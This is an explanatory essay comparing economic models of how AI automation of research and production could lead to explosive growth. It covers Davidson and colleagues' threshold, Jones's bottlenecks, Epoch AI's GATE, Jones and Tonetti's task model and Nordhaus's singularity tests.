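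Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for a wider audience, reports that automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere is enough to double the long-run growth rate. It also says that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final output, but the ratio in the condition is five. The ratio is close to ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

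General research has the smallest weight because extra effort speeds up its progress so little. If research effort in every field grew by 10 per cent a year, chips would eventually improve by 50 per cent a year, software by 10 per cent and general technology by 3.2 per cent. An extra percentage point of general progress is worth far more to the economy than an extra point in chips, but it takes much more research. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

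Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar ranking by informal argument. It puts the probability that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50 per cent, and gives 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures do not independently support the condition, because the essay draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four economists behind the condition.

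### A computing explosion without an economic one

The condition covers both AI labour and output, but AI labour can grow explosively even when output does not. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of software and hardware research but no general research and no work in final output. The sum is 1.2, so AI labour grows explosively. Output would grow at only 2 per cent despite great advances in computing, because both terms in its equation are zero.

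Progress in computing raises output only through the other two terms, AI's work in final production and in general research. If AI does 5 per cent of the tasks in each and AI labour doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 69 per cent, this directly adds 3.5 percentage points to annual growth in final output. General research adds another 1.8 points once it has adjusted to the faster growth in effort. If AI did half of the tasks in each, the same growth in AI labour would add 53 points in total.

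Whether AI speeds up technology only in computing or across the whole economy therefore depends on how much research it can automate. Farming and construction technology speeds up to the extent that AI can do the research in those fields, and even then by much less than computing does.

### Six, nine and sixteen years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long growth would take to accelerate to a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. Full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity in about six years. With 20 per cent automation everywhere it takes about nine years, and with 15 per cent about 16 years.

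With 20 per cent everywhere, the sum in the explosion condition is higher (1.51) than in the six-year case (1.33), yet the singularity comes later. The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the timing depends heavily on how fast each technology is improving at the start. In the simulations, software initially improves by 110 per cent a year (a continuous rate, equivalent to tripling) and hardware by 37 per cent.

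Software can keep up that pace only if research effort grows just as fast. If effort stopped growing, and doubling effort doubled the pace of progress, the rate of software progress would drop from 110 to 52 per cent after one year and to 17 per cent after five. When AI does all software research, every improvement in software also adds to research effort, which exactly offsets the growing difficulty. More and better chips then raise the rate. With only 20 per cent automation, software progress slows at first, and the economy does not speed up until hardware progress does.

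If we ignore population growth and wear on machines, halving all the initial growth rates doubles the time to the singularity. The six-year wait would become 12 years, and the 16-year wait would become 32. Davidson and colleagues point out that close to the threshold, the wait can last many decades even with fast starting rates.

The tripling of software efficiency is an average since 2012. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and co-authors estimate more recent gains at about sixfold a year, so a starting rate of 110 per cent does not seem too fast. The larger uncertainty is how much research effort produced those gains. If the same effort produced a sixfold gain, the software weight would be about 1.6 instead of 1, and software research could explode on its own once AI did more than about 60 per cent of it.

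The weight could also be lower than 1. AI companies increased their spending on computing while they hired researchers, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. If the software weight were below 0.67, full software automation plus 5 per cent elsewhere would no longer produce explosive growth, and the six-year singularity would not occur. The threshold for automation in all four kinds of work depends much less on the software weight. It is 14 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and 12 per cent with a weight of 1.6.

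The 13 per cent threshold is low mainly because hardware has a weight of five. Davidson earlier estimated this weight at 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, using graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, starts from that estimate but assumes that 1 per cent more research spending raises the effective amount of research labour by only 0.35 per cent, which lowers the weight to about 1.8. If AI labour had a similarly limited effect, because chip research also needs expensive factories and experiments, the threshold would be 55 per cent for hardware research alone and 23 per cent for all four.

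**Investment and physical limits.** The simulations imply investment rates of up to 41 per cent of output, compared with a global saving rate of around 27 per cent. Recent growth in computing has also depended on a rising share of spending. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a continuous rate of about 119 per cent a year. If chips improve by 37 per cent a year, most of the remaining growth comes from buying more of them. Spending on chips cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy.

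No real technology improves without limit. *GATE* caps further gains in hardware efficiency at 100,000-fold, based on the physics of current chips. Its default cap on software gains is 10,000-fold, a figure it calls highly speculative. At 110 per cent a year, software would reach its cap in a little over eight years, and in the six-year scenario it would reach it before the singularity. The singularity is therefore best understood as a sign that growth would become very fast before some limit stopped it. The equations don't show how rich the economy would be by then.

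### Bottlenecks in research

With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour, which makes a 13 per cent threshold possible. Many economists doubt this assumption. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts, Aghion and co-authors found in 2017 that AI could in principle produce a singularity by generating ideas, but that the sectors hardest to improve would still limit growth. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to their idea sector.

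In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how strong these bottlenecks could be. He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do, and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would progress if AI improved. In his main examples, he sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

About two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to everything else, including instruments, materials and buildings. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, the laboratory could spend its whole budget on the remaining two-thirds of the work. Progress would speed up by:

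(1 / (2/3))² = 2.25 times

The same formula gives a 125 per cent gain when a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive and workers can move freely to other tasks. Telescopes and centrifuges don't get better when software does, so AI might be able to do only half of the non-human work. In that case, progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.44.

Extending automation to human tasks matters more than making machines smarter. Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster research would go if machines were infinitely productive at the tasks they already do and also took over some of the work people do now.

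| Human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up, his definition of transformative AI, therefore requires machines to take over about half of human research tasks. At exactly half, even infinitely productive machines would fall slightly short. At 60 per cent, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 per cent only about ten times.

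By the same formula, if AI took over 13 per cent of human research tasks and did them infinitely well, with other machines unchanged, research would go only about 20 per cent faster. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, 13 per cent automation everywhere is the threshold for explosive growth. The difference comes almost entirely from the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the first model and 1 in theirs.

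Some direct evidence supports the lower value. In a 2019 study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the elasticity in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study measured how the members of a team combine, and it did not vary what machines could do. AI and people may substitute for one another more easily than two specialists do.

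History also suggests that research has bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones notes that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at nearly that rate. Microscopes and telescopes exceed human eyesight by similar margins. Charles Jones likewise notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones are worth inverting.

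These examples are convincing evidence about tools that do one task extremely well, but weaker evidence about AI that can do many tasks, including choosing the question. The table shows that the limits loosen sharply as the range of tasks widens. Mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so Benjamin Jones expects that AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments and might speed up only modestly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers could avoid some of the need for new experiments by reusing existing data.

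The Baumol effect adds to these limits for the economy as a whole. Benjamin Jones calls the combination a double bottleneck, first among the tasks in each research field and then among the sectors that use the results. He adds that a smaller acceleration would still matter a lot. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would rise almost 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

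His speed-ups are also per dollar of research spending, at a given level of technology. They leave out the feedback in which a richer economy pays for more research, so the total speed-up could be larger. Diminishing returns would reduce it, because a burst of progress makes the next ideas harder to find.

### How fast automation has to move

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The required speed follows from the task formula with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines do a share b of tasks, then:

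AI's weight / people's weight = (b / (1 − b))² × human labour / AI labour

A weight here is the percentage by which total effort rises when labour of that kind increases by 1 per cent. When AI labour becomes abundant, its weight falls. To keep the weight constant, the ratio of machine tasks to human tasks has to double every time AI labour quadruples.

Suppose AI labour doubles every year and AI starts out doing 13 per cent of tasks. Its share of tasks has to reach 50 per cent after about five and a half years and 90 per cent after about 12. From then on, the number of tasks people still do has to halve roughly every two years.

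At recent rates, the requirement is much harder to meet. The computing stock doubles every seven months and software efficiency triples each year, which together multiply AI labour almost tenfold a year. AI's share would have to rise from 13 per cent to 32, 60, 82 and 94 per cent in four successive years. Automation has to speed up if growth does.

With an elasticity of 0.5, explosive growth in this model therefore requires AI to automate 13 per cent of tasks at first and nearly all the rest within years. That brings Davidson and colleagues closer to Charles Jones, who argues that faster growth requires automating most weak links, though they still disagree about how quickly that could happen.

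### GATE, a model without general research

Epoch AI's GATE model also includes software research, hardware research and production, but leaves out research in other fields. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes computing more efficient. More computing allows AI to do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each task. Total factor productivity outside computing stays constant, so all the extra growth comes from the AI labour that the economy can now produce.

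GATE assumes that tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, and gives capital an exponent of 0.35. Epoch AI still finds that growth during the transition would be two to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 per cent a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth exceeds 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent of them.

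A simple calculation helps to explain such high growth despite the bottlenecks. With GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI labour in 30 per cent of tasks would make effective labour about 2.5 times as large, provided that people moved to the other 70 per cent. Output would also rise about 2.5-fold once capital had caught up. If this took five years, growth would average 20 per cent a year. Much of the early boom is therefore a one-off rise in the level of output over a short period, and growth would be much slower if the same rise took 30 years.

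The model has three optional additions that slow growth: investors are unsure whether full automation is possible, AI developers miss out on part of the benefit of their research, and workers cannot change tasks. With all three, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it still exceeds 30 per cent around full automation.

GATE's forecasts for the next few years are much less credible. With its default settings, the model predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also put the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. When the model assumed that investors were uncertain and research went partly unrewarded, the best level was still about 15 per cent of world output. Actual investment was a small fraction of that.

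Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that the model may have flaws that investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight. In GATE, software is a perfect substitute for workers in every task, although AI would need a robot body to do many jobs, and a single planner makes all the investment decisions. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called some of the model's cost assumptions controversial, but found it useful as a starting point for debate.

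GATE's assumption of constant TFP is another reason its growth projections are too conservative. Epoch AI left out general research partly because, under many assumptions, it would make growth accelerate without limit, and the model's method of choosing investment cannot easily handle infinite future consumption. Models driven only by the accumulation of machines and AI labour usually predict that growth levels off after full automation. Adding research outside computing would test whether that prediction holds.

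## Machines in every industry improving as fast as computers

Jones and Tonetti add the research that GATE leaves out, so new ideas in their model improve the machines in every industry. They first use a model of tasks to explain seven decades of US growth, then simulate the future twice with an extended version. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace typical of US private business after 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve at the pace of the computer industry. Almost everything else is the same, so the comparison shows how much growth depends on fast improvement spreading beyond computing.

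### Tasks for people and machines

Production requires a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × people

Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so every task is essential. Machines can therefore replace people in one task while making them more valuable in others.

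Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and processes 10 invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $4. A firm automates the job once a machine can do it for the same cost. Machines then improve by 10 per cent a year and clerks by 0.5 per cent, while wages and rental costs stay the same. After seven years, an invoice costs about $2.05 with the machine and would cost $3.86 with a clerk. The firm saves nothing at the time of the switch, when the two costs are equal, so the whole saving comes afterwards.

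Automation also spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. Jones and Tonetti use this to explain why capital in US private business became less effective between 1950 and 2023, even though TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year. When they split that growth between the two inputs, labour became 2.3 per cent more effective each year and capital became 1.0 per cent less effective. According to the model, capital became less effective because it had to cover more tasks, which left less of it for each one, not because machines got worse.

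The model's list of tasks never changes, even though some work, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, just as farmers have tilled soil by hand, with an ox and with a tractor steered by GPS. When every task is essential, adding one creates another possible bottleneck and can reduce output. They also explored a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions.

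### Machines and people since 1950

The model splits TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = common improvement + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Common improvement is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any other productivity growth that affects all tasks, such as growth from allocating resources better between firms. The second part of growth is the extra gain from using machines that improve faster than people. This gain is proportional to the capital share, because machines do only some of the work.

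Nobody can observe either part directly, but the rise in labour's effectiveness gives a way to estimate them:

growth in labour's effectiveness = common improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)

The automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, averaged 1.7 per cent in private business. With σ at 0.3, common improvement was 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1 per cent a year, so the machines' lead over people has to account for all of the 1.2 per cent TFP growth. Dividing that growth by a capital share of 0.35 gives a lead of about 3.6 percentage points a year.

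This figure is a lower bound if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Economists justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Long calculations took clerks many hours but were easy to automate, while folding laundry is easy for people and hard to automate. The assumption is plausible and economists could test it, but so far it rests on this general pattern.

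Official TFP figures already exclude the effect of more education, which helps explain the finding that people have hardly improved at their tasks since 1950. Jones and Tonetti also suggest that a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

They then calculate how much TFP growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks. The calculation starts in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the other industries.

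| Industry | TFP growth, % a year | Automation rate, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

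The loss in private business is so large because better machines would have kept making the same tasks cheaper. By 2023, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with an actual 42 per cent. Machines would still have been improving quickly, but with little effect on the economy. Losses are smaller in most other industries partly because automation stops 37 years later.

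The 87 per cent figure shows that better machines produced sustained growth only because firms kept finding new uses for them. It is not a forecast of what a ban on automation would have done, because Jones and Tonetti keep the pace of machine improvement unchanged in this calculation. If firms could not have automated anything new, researchers would probably have worked on other problems.

### Automation rates from a language model

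No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti got the automation rate using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports. They chose this over having research assistants comb through the history of each industry.

The model first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry. Each had to be something people could do in principle and that firms already did in 1950, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens. The model then estimated what percentage of each task machines did at points about a decade apart. The average across all tasks for private business was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

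This appears to be a first attempt. The published instructions for motor vehicles include a direction to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but the March version has no margin of error.

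The historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that estimate, common improvement in private business rises from −0.1 to 1.1 per cent a year, and machines' lead over people in annual improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The lead falls from 9.5 points to 2.0 in computers and becomes negative in software. These leads are lower bounds, so machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

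An error of that size is plausible. With machines doing 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, the automation rate would be half as high if their share in 2023 were 64 per cent instead of 81. Two careful historians could easily disagree by that much about how automated American business is.

The results also depend on the elasticity. At σ = 0.1, the machines' lead in private business is 2.2 points and the lost growth is 57 per cent. At σ = 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the loss is 134 per cent, so TFP would have fallen without further automation. Automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth in private business in all these cases, so the result is less sensitive to the elasticity than to the automation rate.

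### Two runs of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that grows with research spending. Research takes a fixed share of output, and ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. A 1 per cent larger stock makes people 0.5 per cent more productive at every task. It makes machines 4.1 per cent more productive in the run that continues past trends, and 10 per cent more productive in the run where machines everywhere improve at the computer industry's pace. The stock grows by about 1 per cent a year at first, so these percentages are also roughly the initial yearly rates of improvement.

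Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for research that improves machines further. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel. It operates in both runs, but the tasks that people still do slow it down.

If past trends continue, growth in income per person starts at 2 per cent a year in 2020 and rises very slowly. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti write that growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, although the 13 per cent gain implies that it reaches that rate nearer to 2060.

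The flywheel may explain little of even this small acceleration. At the start of the simulation, other productivity is falling, as the data imply it was, and this takes 0.6 percentage points a year off growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag gradually disappears, which would by itself add about as much to growth as the whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent.

If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers, economic growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May 2026, Jones presented a faster version of this scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere".

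| Year | Growth, March paper | Growth, May slides | Income relative to 2% trend, March paper | Income relative to 2% trend, May slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | not given | not given | 7.4 | 23.5 |

The run that continues the past changed much less between the two versions. Its income in 2060 is 15 per cent above trend in the May slides and 13 per cent above trend in the other version.

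Most of the initial jump in growth from 2.0 to 4.2 per cent comes directly from machines improving by about 10 per cent a year instead of 4.1. Multiplying the extra 5.9 points by a capital share of about 0.4 gives 2.4 points of growth. The later rise comes from faster automation and from the research that higher output pays for.

The run is much milder than its label on the slides suggests. It covers economy-wide improvement in machines, but not every industry matching the computer industry's TFP growth. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year, and the machines' lead over people explains only about 3.9 points of that (0.41 × 9.5). The other 9.0 points are common improvement, which the run does not extend to other industries. If TFP in every industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year, long-run growth would be about 21 per cent (12.8 divided by a labour share of 0.6).

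Both runs start in 2020. At the computer industry's pace, income per person would already have been growing by about 5 per cent in 2025, but total US output grew by only 2.2 per cent that year. The dates make more sense as years since machines everywhere began to improve as fast as computers. If that happened in 2027, growth would be close to 10 per cent in 2047.

### Three endings for the capital share

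In the long run, the outcome depends on the tasks that are hardest for machines. There is little historical evidence about them, because firms automate the easier tasks first. Jones and Tonetti therefore run each simulation with three different endings.

If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. In this case, income would become infinite in about two centuries if past trends continue, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

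If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, all income eventually goes to labour rather than capital, because the output of machines doing the other 97 per cent becomes so abundant. Growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at what they do.

In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The capital share then settles at about 36 per cent, close to its level today, because better machines and further automation offset each other, as in Jones and Liu's model. Growth can still speed up because people concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks.

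If past trends continue, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. An economist in 2090 with perfect data on growth and income shares could not tell whether the capital share was heading for 100, 0 or 36 per cent. A stable labour share over the next few decades would therefore be very weak evidence about whether machines will eventually do everything. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers, the paths separate by the 2050s.

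### How feedback turns into an explosion

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in a single number, Φ. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent. Research spending also rises by 1 per cent, which eventually increases the stock of ideas by a third of a per cent. The new ideas make people and machines more productive, and the economy accumulates more capital. Φ is the percentage by which output per person rises as a result:

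Φ = 1/3 × (effect of ideas on people + capital share / labour share × effect of ideas on machines)

With a capital share of 36 per cent, the ratio of the two shares is about 0.57. The two runs then give:

continuing the past: 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

computer industry's pace: 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06

Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one, because each round of feedback is smaller than the one before. That rate depends on population growth, as in other semi-endogenous models. If Φ is above one, each round is larger and growth explodes, even if the human share of tasks never reaches zero.

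The constant rate in the first case is:

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With a population that grows by 1 per cent a year, this gives 0.95 × 1 / 0.05, or 19 per cent a year. So even when AI only continues past trends, the model eventually produces growth that no country has ever sustained, though this takes far longer than a century. Population growth of 0.5 per cent would halve the figure, and a constant population would reduce it to zero.

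A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one to settle whether growth would explode. If the stable capital share were 38 per cent instead of 36 and nothing else changed, Φ would be slightly above one. In Jones's May slides, the stable share is 38.2 per cent, although he may have changed other parameters too.

For values above one, a simplified version of the model gives a rough date for the explosion:

years until infinite income = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

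At the computer industry's pace, the formula gives 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes almost 40, because the last human tasks hold output back for longer than the simple formula allows. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.40 with past trends continuing. With initial growth of 1.4 per cent, the formula then gives 178 years, so an economy can be well past the threshold for explosive growth and show no sign of it for generations.

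### The dispute over weak links

On the path with a stable capital share, and once other productivity has stopped falling, growth follows a simple rule:

growth per person = human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)

Historically, machines have taken over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 per cent a year, that rate gives growth of 2.9 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent requires machines to take over 6.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 30 per cent requires about 21 per cent. At 30 per cent growth, the human share of tasks halves about every three and a half years, compared with every 41 years at the historical automation rate.

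The rule above suggests that the slow growth in these runs is due more to the automation rate than to the low elasticity (σ). Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the historical automation rate increases growth from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent, while a tenfold increase in the automation rate brings it to about 25 per cent. Critics often blame the elasticity instead, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the slow growth almost entirely to it.

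Jones and Tonetti's revisions support this. They used an elasticity of 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and the version that Bayesian Investor read in July used 0.2. If past trends continue, projected income in 2060 is 19 per cent above trend in the January version, 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in the May slides. The results stay close because they refit the model to the same history each time. A higher elasticity makes each automated task more valuable, but it also implies that other sources of growth were weaker in the past.

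The elasticity matters much more for one-off gains. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19 per cent if AI took over cognitive work and so replaced half of all inputs. The infinite-productivity formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 per cent, and at 0.5 output would double. Jones and Tonetti argue for a low value because estimates for capital and labour set an upper limit. That argument supports a figure below 0.5 but does not distinguish between 0.2 and 0.4.

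The more important disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. On this view, the weak links after 2030 will mostly be inputs such as energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks will stop mattering because people will no longer do the tasks that limit growth.

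Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti's data contain almost nothing about current AI, because the figures for four of the six industries end in 2017 and even those for private business end in 2023. Bayesian Investor also argues that earlier machines each did one job, whereas recent AI systems learn skills that carry over to other jobs. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are cited as further evidence because they show a steady rise in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

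This objection is strong for work done on a computer, where AI has improved far faster than an automation rate of 1.7 or even 4 per cent a year would suggest. It is weaker for physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now mainly need more training data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering, but it is still a prediction that progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, supported only by early research on robot dexterity.

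Jones expects the last steps to be slow. He points to self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a driverless race in 2005. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Conversable Economist adds that slow organisational and political change can be a weak link too. These examples are good evidence that adoption takes time, but none of the technologies could help solve the problems that delayed them.

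Jones and Tonetti describe their two runs as extremes and expect the real path to mix them. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, the faster run is not an upper limit. That run starts with an automation rate of 4 per cent a year, taken from an industry that automated quickly by the standards of 1987 to 2017. Bayesian Investor accepts the model and expects it to produce the higher forecast when given a faster automation rate.

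**Ways around bottlenecks.** In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) questions both the model's structure and its inputs. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion in every task. In practice, companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back, because improving it pays most.

That incentive also existed in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. Engineers in 1960 also worked on the most expensive bottlenecks they could find. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes research easier to redirect than it used to be. This is plausible, because a company can move a million copies of an AI system to a new problem overnight, while retraining engineers takes years.

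The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. Doubling research spending eventually produces a third of a doubling in ideas, which is close to Davidson and colleagues' estimate for general technology but far below their estimates for software and chips. Jones and Tonetti therefore leave out the two fields where extra research accomplishes most. Including them would speed up growth, but mainly to the extent that better computing helps automate work elsewhere.

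Coey also doubts that the returns to research will stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments. A small improvement would change the long-run result. If the eventual gain in ideas from 1 per cent more research rose from 0.33 to 0.36 per cent, Φ would pass one even if past trends continued. The near future would hardly change, however. Even if the gain rose to 0.5 per cent, making Φ about 1.4, the rough formula with initial growth of 2 per cent still puts infinite income more than a century away.

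Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number grows through investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. Its machines can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would change the results only if they improved or multiplied faster than other machines. GATE and the model of Davidson and colleagues both allow for this, and both produce much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti's model.

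Last, Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner in a task. The model rules this out, because either people or machines do the whole of each task. Jones and Tonetti deal with shared work by splitting a task into smaller ones, some human and some automated. If an electrician uses AI to find a fault, for example, the diagnosis would count as the machine's task and the repair as the electrician's.

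This works well when the parts are separable, but not when AI makes the electrician better at the repair itself. Jones and Tonetti chose their rate of human improvement, 0.5 per cent a year, by introspection, to fit the low common improvement in their data. If working with AI raised that rate to 2 per cent, growth on the stable-share path would be 1.5 percentage points higher, and an economy in which some tasks always need people would keep growing by 2 per cent a year instead of 0.5.

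## What productivity, prices and income shares show so far

Data that statisticians already collect should differ depending on where technology improves. If only computing improves quickly, output per hour should rise most in industries that make computers or use many of them. Official TFP figures count equipment as an input, so an insurer that buys better servers should show more capital per worker and higher output per hour, but little extra TFP growth. If technology improves in every sector, TFP growth should rise in most industries, including those that use little computing.

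| What improves | Where TFP growth rises | Computing's share of income | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | Mainly in industries that make computing | Flat, or falling if the elasticity of substitution is below one | Little change |
| TFP in all sectors | In most industries | Little change | Little change |
| Machines in all sectors, without extra automation | Mainly in industries that make machines | Little change | Falling if the elasticity is below one |
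| Machines that replace workers | In the industries that automate | Rising if computers do the work | Rising |

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) used predictions like these to test whether explosive growth was near. His model combines labour with information capital, which improves by 10 per cent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, capital's share of income falls to zero and income per person eventually stops growing. If it is above one, capital's share approaches 100 per cent and growth keeps speeding up, even though the rate of innovation never changes, as *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias notes.

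Nordhaus sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 per cent a year. In his model, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth passes that threshold when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. Six of his tests follow from this model.

| Prediction if a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly down | Fail |
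| Capital's share of income rises | Up by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Pass |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Fail |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell slightly | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Pass |
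| Wage growth rises | Real pay growth in private business slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% | Fail |

Nordhaus's seventh test was whether consumers substitute so easily towards goods that get cheaper that fast-improving sectors take a growing share of spending. That would raise total growth, the reverse of the Baumol effect. He compared price and spending changes in up to 90 categories of consumption. The results for 1929 to 2012 imply an elasticity of about 0.56, so sectors with falling prices lost share. The estimate after 1990 is 1.17, but it is not statistically different from one. In a group of well-measured industries, changing shares reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol. Nordhaus counted this test as a fail too.

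Information capital passes the test less clearly than it seems to, because more than half of the intellectual property it included in 2012 was research and development, such as drug trials and car design. If information capital means only software and information processing equipment, its share of private capital was 5.2 per cent in 1990 and 5.3 per cent in 2012.

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two tests that passed and concluded that a singularity was about a century away or more. The paper later appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021). His tests suit a slow approach, in which information capital gradually takes over the economy, but would give little warning of a sudden one. In Hanson's model, for example, all six series could look ordinary until machine workers became cheap enough to employ.

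### The November 2026 productivity release

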